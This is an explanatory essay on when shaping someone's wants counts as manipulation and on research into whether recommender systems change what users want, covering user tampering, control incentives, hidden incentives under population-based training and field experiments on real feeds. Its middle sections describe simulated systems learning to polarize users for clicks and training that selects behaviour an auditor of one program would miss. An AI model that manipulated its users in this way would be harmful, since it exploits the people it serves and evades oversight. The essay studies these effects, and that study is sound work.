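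John Stuart Mill objected that contentment is the wrong measure of a life. In *Utilitarianism* he wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question. People with greater capacities want more and are easier to disappoint, but Mill thought they would never agree to become fools to be content.

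A Stoic would deny that Socrates was dissatisfied. The last saying in Epictetus's handbook is Socrates's remark that his prosecutors could kill him but couldn't hurt him. Socrates wanted little money or comfort and a great deal of understanding, so a person can want less of some things and still have the capacities Mill admired. Mill partly agreed, and Breakey quotes his view that the foundation of a happy life is "not to expect more from life than it is capable of bestowing". So it matters which wants a teacher tries to shrink, and Mill would worry most about shrinking those that exercise the mind.

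The feed is a problem for Mill because by day 60 the user has tried both documentaries and filler and prefers filler. Mill thought that people who have no time or opportunity for higher pleasures lose the capacity for them, and turn to lower ones because they can get or enjoy nothing else. He didn't count such people as competent judges. His account fits the feed's user well. But without separate evidence that someone has lost the capacity, Mill's defenders could use this argument to disqualify anyone who disagrees with them.

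In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes argued that because the powerful can shape people's wants to their own benefit, a lack of complaints doesn't show a lack of domination. To show that this has happened, an observer needs some idea of what people would otherwise want, which Lukes called their real interests. Berlin had already warned that rulers who claim to know what people "really" want can bully them in the name of their real selves. He allowed that outsiders sometimes know better than a person what is good for him, but objected to pretending that the person has therefore chosen it. Lukes's claim is safest where there is evidence of what people wanted before, or of what they ask for once the pressure ends.

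A Stoic might answer Lukes that wanting less is a defence against power, since a master has no hold over someone who wants nothing from him. This defence works against a master who rules by bribes and threats, but not against one who mainly wants people to stop asking for things. An employer who uses bonuses to get longer hours will fail with a Stoic, but one who wants to save the cost of the bonuses would benefit from a staff of Stoics.

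### What counts as manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Some say that manipulators bypass a person's reason. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves people's options alone and perverts the way they reach decisions or form preferences. Berlin, drawing on Kant, argued that pushing people towards goals that the reformer sees and they don't is wrong even when it is kind, because it treats them as objects without wills of their own. But a restaurant that plays soft music also bypasses reason, and few diners would feel wronged. And some manipulators work entirely through reasons, by choosing which true facts to mention.

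Other accounts of manipulation focus on exploiting weaknesses such as loneliness, guilt or tiredness. Robert Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with proper settings, and thinks a manipulator tries to move them away from the settings the manipulator himself regards as proper. On this view, a salesman who stirs up a fear he knows to be groundless is manipulating his customer, but a sincere teacher isn't a manipulator, however bad the teaching.

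Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about digital technology, define manipulation as hidden influence over someone's decisions. This definition is close to Colburn's account of covert influence, and it fits the feed. It has trouble with open manipulation, such as when a relative gets her way by sighing loudly about being left alone at Christmas, even though everyone knows what she is doing.

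None of these accounts covers whether the person really had to go without, or who profits when they stop minding. Judging the four cases below also requires answering those questions.

### Five features and four cases

A Stoic teaches free adults, who have come to him for lessons, to care less about wealth and reputation. A therapist teaches a woman with chronic pain to stop organising her days around getting rid of it. A government causes shortages through mismanagement and then puts up posters praising thrift. An employer refuses a request for higher pay and offers a mindfulness course instead.

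Suppose 200 employees each ask their employer for £1,500 a year, which would cost £300,000, and the course costs £20,000. If either would raise the average answer in the staff satisfaction survey from 6 to 7, the course would achieve this for one fifteenth of the price.

| | Stoic teacher | Therapist | Government | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence open? | Yes | Yes | The posters are, but the cause of the shortages isn't | The course is, but the saving may not be |
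| Does the learner get reasons? | Yes | Yes | Some, with the main fact left out | About stress, but not about pay |
| Is the better option out of reach? | Escaping death is, but wealth may not be | Yes, if doctors have run out of treatments | For households, but not for the government | Not if the firm can afford the rise |
| Does the teacher save money or keep power? | He earns a fee | Hardly, unless an insurer pays her | It stays in office | It saves £280,000 in the first year |
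| Can the learner turn back? | Yes, by leaving | Yes, if a new treatment appears | Only if people haven't learned that wanting more is greedy | They can ask again, but have lost a year's rise |

Someone who teaches people to want less can give them bad reasons as well as no reasons. Epicurus claimed that continuous pain doesn't last long and that long illnesses allow more pleasure than pain. A therapist who said this to a patient with chronic pain would be giving a reason the patient knows from experience to be false. The therapist would do better to say that the struggle against the pain has taken over the patient's life and that other things she values are still possible. This needn't change what the patient prefers. She may still want to be free of pain but stop waiting for that before she visits friends.

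In each case, changing one fact can change the verdict while the advice stays the same. If the Stoic lectures slaves he owns, he is withholding the freedom he tells them not to care about. If an insurer sends patients to the therapist because acceptance costs less than an operation that would help, she is teaching them to live with treatable pain. A government has a much better case for praising thrift during an enemy blockade, because it can't end the shortage by acting differently. Most of the objection to the mindfulness course disappears if the employer also gives staff the pay rise, or shows them accounts proving that the firm can't afford one.

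These variations suggest that the most important factor is whether the teacher controls the supply of what people are taught to want less. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a related point about a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. The argument may be sound, and a friend of the family could put it to them, but the kidnapper can't decently do so because he makes the second premise true. An employer who tells workers that it is healthier not to dwell on money they can't have is in a similar position, though a colleague could give the same advice in good faith.

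The employer can also do wrong without manipulating anyone. It might announce openly that it could afford the rise, prefers to keep the money, and hopes the course will make people mind less. This hides nothing and exploits no one's weakness, and the staff can weigh it like any other offer. But if the pay was unfair before the announcement, it is still unfair. A therapist who secretly hypnotised her patient into accepting incurable pain would gain nothing and deny the patient nothing, yet by Berlin's standard she would still have wronged the patient. A test that covers both cases therefore has to consider whether the influence is open and works through reasons, and also whether the person using it could supply what others want and profits from not doing so.

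Suppose the course works, and an employee sincerely stops caring about money and signs a contract at the old salary. Breakey holds that adapted wants are genuine reasons for a person to give or refuse consent to what happens to her, so her signature counts. But he also argues that they are not a reason to distribute resources or opportunities to other people in the same way, since a want that made sense in her circumstances may not make sense in theirs. The employer therefore can't use her contentment to justify low pay for new staff, and the government can't plan small rations for the next generation on the grounds that this one has got used to them. Her own case is harder, because the party that benefits most from her consent is the one that taught her to give it. Even if the contract is valid, the employer shouldn't treat it as evidence that the salary is fair.

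The feed does worse than any of these teachers because it fails on all five features. Its user can't return to documentaries, since the feed no longer shows them.

### Doesn't all upbringing do this?

Parents shape much of what their children will want. They teach them to share toys, like vegetables and put up with losing, mostly before the children can judge these lessons. If it were wrong to shape someone's wants without their informed agreement, every parent and school would be doing wrong. So shaping wants can't be wrong in itself, and a company may ask why it should be held to a stricter rule than a family.

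The first part of this objection is correct, which is why the five features concern how and why someone shapes another person's wants. The comparison between a company and a family is weaker. A small child has no settled wants for parents to leave alone, and other children and advertisers will shape the child's wants if the parents don't. The feed's user already had tastes that the team could have left alone.

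The features also separate good upbringing from bad, although reasons have to come later, when the child can follow them. Berlin quotes the German philosopher Fichte's promise that pupils "will later recognize the reasons" for what their educator does now. Later approval alone can't justify an education, any more than it can justify the feed. The promise is more convincing when the education also teaches children to question it and leaves them able to live differently. A religious family leaves its children a way to turn back if it lets them meet people of other faiths, but makes turning back very hard if it tells them they will lose every relative by leaving.

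Parents can also profit. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game and would count it a loss if anyone forbade her to play. Her parents exploited her, but her love of tennis still deserves respect. Taking the game away would hurt her again without undoing the first injury. Likewise, a team that discovers what its feed has done to a user owes them an explanation and the documentaries it held back, but it has no right to take away the filler the user now enjoys.

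## Why would a learning system change what its users want?

A learning system can change what its users want without anyone planning it, whereas Amy's parents had a plan for her when they pushed her towards tennis. The best-known explanation comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he claims that a system that maximizes clicks does better if it makes its users more predictable, because it can then send them things they are sure to click on. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 2019 talk in which Russell said that reinforcement learning "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". He explained that such a system acts on the world to raise its reward, and that here the world includes the user's brain.

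Two years later, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, still called it a hypothesis that social media algorithms do this. *Discovering Agents* (2022) summarizes one version, in which feeds nudge people towards extreme views because it is easier to predict what people with extreme views will click on.

### Easier to predict or easier to satisfy

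Changing its users can help a system by making them easier to predict or easier to satisfy, and writers often confuse the two. Suppose a user clicks on 40 of every 100 political posts, and a system has to guess whether the user will click on each one. Its best strategy is to guess "no" every time, which is right 60 times out of 100. The table shows what happens if the user changes.

| Clicks per 100 posts | Best guess | Correct guesses per 100 |
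|---|---|---|
| 40 (before any change) | No click | 60 |
| 75 | Click | 75 |
| 10 | No click | 90 |

A system scored on clicks gains if a user's chance of clicking rises from 40 to 75 percent and loses if it falls to 10 percent. A system scored on correctly guessing whether the user will click gains in both cases, and it gains more from the fall.

As Russell says, predictable users can also bring in more clicks when the system has to choose between items. Suppose someone wants sport on half of all days and politics on the other half, and clicks only when the feed shows what they want that day. A feed that can't detect which they want gets 50 clicks in 100 days. If the person comes to want politics on 90 days out of 100, the feed can show politics every day and get 90 clicks. The extra clicks come from the person being easier to predict, since they still want one item a day and are no easier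 to satisfy.

In the invented video feed, by contrast, guessing played no part. The feed gained because the new taste was cheaper to supply.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, mention both kinds of gain and add that a system can improve its predictions by driving away the people whose behaviour it predicts badly. Newcomers then find that the remaining users are much like each other, and some of the newcomers leave too. The average user is then different, even if no individual has changed.

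### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram helps researchers work out which things a system could gain by influencing. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for the score it maximizes, and circles for other relevant factors. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what information the system has when it decides.

Carey and colleagues diagram a social media feed with a square for the choice of posts, a diamond for the number of clicks over some period, and two circles for the user's opinions before and after seeing the posts. An arrow runs from the posts to the later opinions, because what people read can influence them, and another runs from the later opinions to the clicks.

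A circle on a path of solid arrows from the square to the diamond marks a possible incentive, because the decision can affect the score through it. The user's later opinions are on such a path, but their original opinions are not, because the feed can't change what a user thought before it showed them anything. Carey and colleagues call this kind of incentive a control incentive, while *Agent Incentives* (2021), which Everitt also co-wrote, calls it an "instrumental control incentive".

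A system has a control incentive on something only if it would gain from changing it and its actions can change it. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, but it has no control incentive on the resignation if none of its moves can cause it.

The path shows only that an incentive is possible. The exact definition compares two expected scores. Let U be the score from the best decision, X the user's tastes, and d some other decision the system could have made. Write U(X_d) for the score if the system kept to its best decision but the tastes turned out as d would have made them. There is a control incentive on the tastes if, for some d,

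E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

(The full definition adds that this must hold for every best decision, in at least one situation the system may face.)

In the video feed example, suppose the team can choose only between showing the mixed feed every day and showing filler every day. Filler scores higher over 100 days, with 800 points. If the user instead had the tastes that the mixed feed would have left them with, the same filler would earn 400. The scores differ, so there is a control incentive, and half of filler's score depends on the change in the user's tastes.

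Over 30 days, the mixed feed is the better choice, with 174 points. If the user's tastes had changed on day 21 anyway, the same feed would have scored 188. These scores differ too, so there is still a control incentive, even though the best feed over 30 days doesn't change the user's tastes. A control incentive means that the system can affect the user's tastes and that those tastes affect its score, but the system wouldn't necessarily score higher by changing them.

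Everitt and colleagues point out that the diagram alone can show that an incentive is absent but never that one is present. An arrow from posts to opinions means only that posts may change opinions, and some users may read them without changing their minds.

Carey and colleagues also use the diagram to suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of the clicks the user makes. This removes the path through the user's later opinions. The model must not reflect the effects of earlier influence, so they suggest building it from data in which each person saw only one post. *Discovering Agents* adds that developers commonly build such models from past clicks. A change in how people react to posts would then also change the predictions, which can bring the incentive back. Even a successful redesign leaves the arrow from posts to opinions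 in place, so the feed may still change people as a side effect, as a comment on the forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* notes.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans applied these diagrams to feeds that use reinforcement learning over many recommendations. They call it "user tampering" when a system influences people's opinions through its recommendations as part of a policy that maximizes their long-term engagement. They treat preferences, opinions, beliefs and interests as interchangeable, so the term covers changed beliefs as well as changed wants.

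Such a system records what people click on, but not why. In one example, Alice and Bb each click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on a later article about federal politics. The diagram should therefore include users' hidden interests, which adds a path from a recommendation to the user's interests, then to the user's later clicks, and then to the reward.

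Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when a system can raise its expected reward by influencing its users' interests. A system "exploits" user tampering when its policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. Learnability is a property of the training set-up, so tampering can be learnable even if the system never discovers it.

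Changing what users want differs from tampering with a reward function. In a feed, the reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, and the user is part of the environment. Changing the user changes how the environment responds but not the rule. Several proposed safeguards against reward tampering don't carry over, because they assume that the hidden quantity, here the user's interests, doesn't affect what the system observes. In a feed, those interests produce the clicks the system learns from.

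Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a system would exploit user tampering by simulating a feed that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for each of the other sources. They assumed every post from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75 percent chance. They based this on studies in which seeing opposing views on social media increased polarization.

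The trained system followed much the same pattern with the left-wing users. In roughly the first quarter of the session it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the users' political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session it showed mainly left-wing posts, which by then got far more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this pattern with centrists, since opposing posts had no effect on them. It also used the same three phases with users it had not encountered in training.

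An example with invented numbers shows why this increases total clicks. If each right-wing post raises the strong left user's click rate on left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value, seven such posts take it from 40 percent to the 75 percent limit. The system loses 0.3 expected clicks on each of the seven, or 2.1 in all. Each later left-wing post then gets 0.35 more expected clicks, so six of them make up the loss, and about fifteen are still to come.

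Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a cruder policy that didn't aim to polarize anyone. It recommended the first ten posts at random, then stuck with whichever source had done best, and it earned a similar reward. They find this alarming because the learning system still kept arriving at the polarizing policy over several rounds of retraining. But the similar rewards could also mean that there was little to gain from deliberate polarization in this simulation. The cruder policy also polarizes users by accident, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side, which makes the comparison less informative.

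The researchers say they built the polarizing effect into the simulation. The simulation shows that a learner can find and use such an effect if it exists.

### Selecting the versions that change people

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a system to look 30 steps ahead, so it isn't surprising that it gave up early clicks to get more later. Krueger and colleagues had asked whether a system could end up doing the same when its designers wanted it to consider only the present.

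Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives that its own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be good. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to make its own predictions wrong by getting drivers to brake in time.

An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is hidden if the system behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and revealed if the system, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. A system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a feed may have an incentive to drive away unpredictable users but never pursue it because it can't work out which posts would do that.

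The first test is a prediction task. At each step a program predicts two numbers, and its loss is the squared error, so lower is better. Both numbers vary at random around 0, so the best prediction for each is 0 if the program doesn't influence them. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step.

If the first number normally has variance σ² and the second has variance 1, honest predictions cost σ² + 1 a step on average. A program that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number pays

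0 + 1 + 0.5² = 1.25

a step once the trick has taken effect. The trick is therefore worthwhile whenever σ² is more than 0.25. On the step when the program first uses it, though, it only adds to the loss.

Ordinary training adjusts each prediction to reduce the current loss, which moves both predictions towards 0. Programs that learned this way almost never used the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many programs train side by side, each in its own copy of the task. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst fifth of the programs with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the settings that control how they learn. A program that happens to predict more than 0.5 gets an easier task, scores better and is more likely to be copied. Programs in large populations often failed the test, and they failed more when copying was more frequent.

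The score was the same in both cases, and only the training method differed. The invented team did something similar when it kept whichever version of its feed had the highest total after 100 days.

In a second test, a program chooses at each step whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses it half a point now but gains it one point at the next step, so a program that always cooperates earns half a point more per step than one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues had the program maximize only its immediate reward, which should lead it to defect. It did so with ordinary training, but with population-based training it often cooperated.

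Even without a population, a one-step horizon doesn't guarantee that a system will behave myopically. In tests with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, the program came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only under certain starting conditions, without which it always defected. Because the program usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defected after defecting, for a reward of −½. It therefore credited its current action with a reward that its previous action had earned.

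### The simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. The researchers designed the simulation so that seeing an article always increases that type of user's interest in its topic, and users return more often when the top article interests them more. The network was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks, whereas the political simulation rewarded the clicks themselves, so this experiment is about users who are easier to predict.

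With population-based training, the networks became accurate sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps it had typically collapsed to a single type.

The simulation was built so that the feed changes its users, so these results aren't evidence that real feeds do. They do suggest that population-based training, which picks winners among competing versions of a system, can increase the change. This held only for networks that were more than 60 percent accurate; below that, population-based training produced less change than ordinary training. The pattern also depended on the user base starting out evenly mixed and on people joining or leaving faster than their interests changed.

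Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a program makes its environment easier, the next program to arrive there gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage over it. In the two simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten programs with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

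In the news feed, context swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the technique doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best behaviour in one may not be the best in another.

The video feed suggests a further difficulty with swapping. A version that shows a new user filler for 20 days falls 36 points behind the mixed feed, and another version then takes over the changed user. That user now gives filler 9 points a day, while the mixed feed earns an average of 7.2. Once enough users have changed, versions that show filler score higher than the mixed feed even if they never changed anyone themselves.

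### What an incentive does and doesn't prove

A system that gains by changing people isn't necessarily manipulating them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentive, intent, covertness and harm, which definitions of manipulation tend to combine.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward or lowers the loss it receives in training. A system with an incentive to manipulate may still not learn to do so, because it may have too little data or capacity to find the behaviour, or its training may settle on something else. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive. A system with random settings could manipulate someone by accident, though this is extremely unlikely, and a language model could pick up manipulative habits by imitating text on the internet. Carroll and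 colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. That is a good reason to remove such incentives, but finding one doesn't prove that a particular system manipulates people.

A system has intent, in the sense used here, if we can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, whether or not the system is conscious. One way to look for intent is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether the system adapts. The political simulation provides some evidence of this kind, because the system polarized only the users who responded to opposing posts.

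The prediction test is less clear. Under population-based training, each program reduces only its current error, but the copying keeps the programs that happen to benefit from the trick. If anything resembles planning, it is the procedure as a whole, so an auditor who examined one program would miss it. Carroll and colleagues raise the same possibility for companies, where repeatedly retraining and adjusting a system that optimizes only short-term scores might still favour long-term manipulation if it increases profits.

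Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. On this account, influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Colburn's test is stricter, since he objects only to influences that couldn't work if the person knew about them. But it is hard to say what someone has to be unaware of for an influence to be covert. Most people know that an algorithm picks their posts, but few know how, and its designers may not fully understand it either. Researchers can't simply ask users whether a feed has changed them, because asking may encourage them to say yes.

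To establish harm, we need to know how the person would have fared otherwise. If we compare people with how they were at the start, every change looks harmful, even a reader becoming better informed. If we compare them with how they would have been without the recommender, we have to decide what they would have had instead, such as posts in date order, a competitor's feed or no platform.

Influencing people can also be a system's main purpose. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that uses reinforcement learning to choose the order of maths exercises. The software has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. A rule against every incentive to influence people would forbid such software.

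On these four points, the filler feed has an incentive once the score covers at least 32 days. Its influence is covert in the ordinary sense, because the team told the user nothing. Its intent is doubtful if the team only kept the version with the best total. Whether it harmed the user depends on whether we judge by the user's original tastes or the later ones.

### What later work changed

The 2020 and 2021 experiments used technology that is now outdated. The political simulation used a simple form of Q-learning instead of the neural networks that large platforms use, because the simple form is guaranteed in theory to find the best policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans listed a replication with neural networks, longer sessions and more realistic users as future work.

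Some of the follow-up work studied manipulation that the designer intended, whereas Russell had worried about systems whose designers wanted only clicks. In his master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) rewarded simulated systems for pushing users' political beliefs in a chosen direction. He wrote that he didn't mean to prove that this was happening on real platforms, or even that it was possible with the technology of the time.

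Later theory further confirmed the role of the horizon, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalized in general terms in 2024. It also showed why researchers shouldn't look only for systems that plan ahead. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a common kind of recommender that treats each person's tastes as fixed while its recommendations change them. Such a system can't plan to change anyone's tastes because it doesn't account for that possibility. But it learns from clicks that its own recommendations helped produce, so people's tastes and its estimates of them can change together.

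Platforms had a good reason to lengthen their horizons. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reported in 2023 that YouTube, Meta and others seemed to be considering more powerful reinforcement learning aimed at long-term measures, and that one of the original motives was to reduce clickbait. A headline that disappoints people gets a click today but may make them less likely to visit next month, so a longer horizon makes clickbait less attractive. It also gives a system time to benefit from changing the people who stay, as the filler feed does over 100 days but not over 30.

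## Have recommender systems changed what people want?

In the simulations, feeds narrowed or polarized their users because the researchers had assumed that posts change people. Only experiments with real people can test that assumption, and a positive result is harder to recognise than it seems.

Suppose someone watched ten documentaries a month before joining a video service, and a year later watches two a month. The service may offer fewer of them. The person may have fallen into the habit of letting the next video play, although they would still pick a documentary from a list. They may have come to believe that documentaries are biased. Or they may want documentaries less than they did. The service's viewing records would look the same in each case.

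To find a change in wants, researchers would have to offer everyone the same choice, with documentaries as easy to get as anything else. They would then compare people who had used the feed with similar people who hadn't, because tastes also change with age, the season and the news. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) call the difference between the groups an induced preference shift. To learn whether the shift lasts, researchers would have to offer the choice again some weeks after people had stopped using the feed. Several of the experiments below do part of this, but none does all of it.

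### Ratings that follow a false prediction

In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and co-authors showed people the ratings that a recommender had supposedly predicted they would give to a television programme or to jokes. The researchers had raised or lowered some of these predictions. After people watched the programme or read the jokes, their own ratings shifted in the same direction, roughly in proportion to the change.

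Psychologists call this anchoring. The experiments show that ratings are easy to influence, but not that wants are. Someone who sees a prediction of 4.5 stars and gives 4 instead of 3 may have enjoyed the programme more, or may have started from the prediction and adjusted it a little. Participants gave their ratings straight after watching or reading, so the results don't show whether the effect would have lasted a week.

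Suggestions affect choices as well as ratings. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely. A system that learns from such ratings and choices therefore learns partly from its own suggestions.

### Experiments on political opinion

Several large experiments on real feeds measured political attitudes instead of tastes. During the 2020 US election, academic researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Andrew Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen users from the usual algorithmic feed to one in date order for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the date-ordered feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their political attitudes, polarization and knowledge did not change significantly.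 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures chosen in advance.

These are strong null results, but they measure only the effect of removing an algorithmic feed. Most of the users had presumably spent years with one. If those years changed them in a lasting way, three months without the feed would not reveal it.

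Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. In 2023, working independently of X, they recruited nearly 5,000 of its active US users, according to Bocconi University, and randomly assigned them to an algorithmic or a date-ordered feed for seven weeks. Some users switched from the date-ordered feed to the algorithmic one, and others switched the opposite way.

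Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, Gauthier and colleagues report. Switching it off had little effect on people's views or on whom they followed, according to Nature Asia. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people said they supported. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that party identities may take longer than a few weeks to shift.

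Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news media, and users responded by following conservative activists. They kept following these activists after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts would still have appeared in a date-ordered feed. This explains how the effect could last without a lasting change in what people want.

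Another possible explanation is that the two groups of users differed. Those who had been reading posts in date order may have been more open to influence by an algorithm that was new to them, or may have differed in ways that had led them to avoid it.

The priority people gave to political issues is the closest thing to a want that these experiments measured. Someone who puts crime above health care is ranking what they would like a government to deal with. But they may do so because they have read more about crime and now believe it is rising, which need not mean that what they care about has changed.

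The experiments on YouTube's recommendations found even less. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that looked like YouTube and varied how partisan its recommendations were. People watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views. The researchers detected no polarizing effect of more partisan recommendations on attitudes.

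That is good evidence that an evening of slanted recommendations does not make people extreme, but weak evidence about a year of them. The invented feed's user, after all, showed no change for 20 days. In an earlier version of the research, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) also point out that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs almost 10,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 52 percent. But on a platform with 400 million users, that shift would amount to 8 million people.

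Feeds seem to change people's feelings more readily than their opinions. During the 2024 US election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of volunteers so that they saw more or fewer posts hostile to the other party. This changed how warmly people felt towards that party by about two points on a scale of 100. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this helps to explain the earlier null results, since changing a feed's political slant often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warned that the effects were short-term and that the study took place when the campaign was at its most heated.

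### A reminder to go to sleep

Political experiments mostly study how the feed affects people. A field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform also measured how the feed changed in response to users.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyse a campaign that the platform ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform slightly raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

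The clips had the opposite of their intended effect. In the campaign week, the group with the bonus spent 14.75 percent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the comparison group, and 2.18 percent more time overall. Only 18.5 percent of the group with the bonus had seen a reminder clip, against 2.3 percent of the comparison group. If the clips caused the whole difference, late-night use rose by about 93 percent among the people who saw one because of the bonus. That is a surprisingly large effect for a single short clip, and it needs to be replicated on another platform.

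Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week after the campaign, while the effect on total use stayed near 1 percent for six weeks and then faded. Over those eight weeks, videos about games rose from 3.92 percent of recommendations to about 4.07 percent, and videos about books fell from 1.26 percent to 1.23 percent.

Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. The system had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little chance to learn that those users liked them. Because of the bonus, they saw such a video and responded, and the system adjusted what it showed them afterwards. In support, viewing rose most for subjects that fans of celebrity videos already tended to watch. Viewing of live streams, which lie outside the short-video recommender, didn't change.

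The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Users also became more likely to watch the videos the feed showed them in almost every category. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category, but they can't fully rule out that the clips made people like the platform more in general. They also expected the largest response from users who had been seeing a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

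On their account, the system discovered wants that people already had. Or a friendly message from a famous actor may have made some viewers want such videos, which the system then kept recommending. Viewing records can't show which explanation is right, and nobody asked the users what they wanted, or whether they were glad to have stayed up. Still, the experiment gives good evidence that a brief change in what people see can alter their recommendations for weeks, because it had a random comparison group and followed users for two months.

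### Learning from choices the system caused

Models of feedback loops describe how this can narrow what people choose. Suppose someone likes politics and cooking equally and clicks on half of the posts they see about either. Their feed shows ten posts a day and happens to start with six on politics and four on cooking, so it gets three clicks on politics and two on cooking. Each day it divides the ten places in proportion to the previous day's clicks, then moves one more place to the leading subject. On day 2 it shows seven posts on politics, and by day 5 it shows nothing else. The person still likes both subjects equally and still clicks on five posts a day, but all of those clicks are now on politics, so they appear to care only about that.

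In this example the choices narrow but the tastes don't. Whether tastes follow depends on a further assumption, which Mollabagher and Naghizadeh make explicit. They represent a person's view, or taste in films, as a number between −1 and 1. For someone without friends who influence them, each click changes it by the rule

new taste = a × original taste + b × current taste + (1 − a − b) × recommendation.

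With a at 0.5 and b at 0.3, a person whose taste starts at 0 and who keeps clicking on recommendations at 1 moves to 0.2, then 0.26, and levels off at about 0.29. If they stop clicking, the recommendation drops out and the other two weights grow so that they sum to 1. Their taste falls to 0.11, then 0.04, and soon gets close to 0.

The recovery comes entirely from a, the pull of the original taste, which Mollabagher and Naghizadeh include because of a psychological theory that people return to a baseline. If a were zero, which their model rules out, the taste would go to 1 and stay there after the person stopped clicking. So whether feeds change people permanently depends on the value of a, which the model assumes and none of the field experiments described here estimates for tastes.

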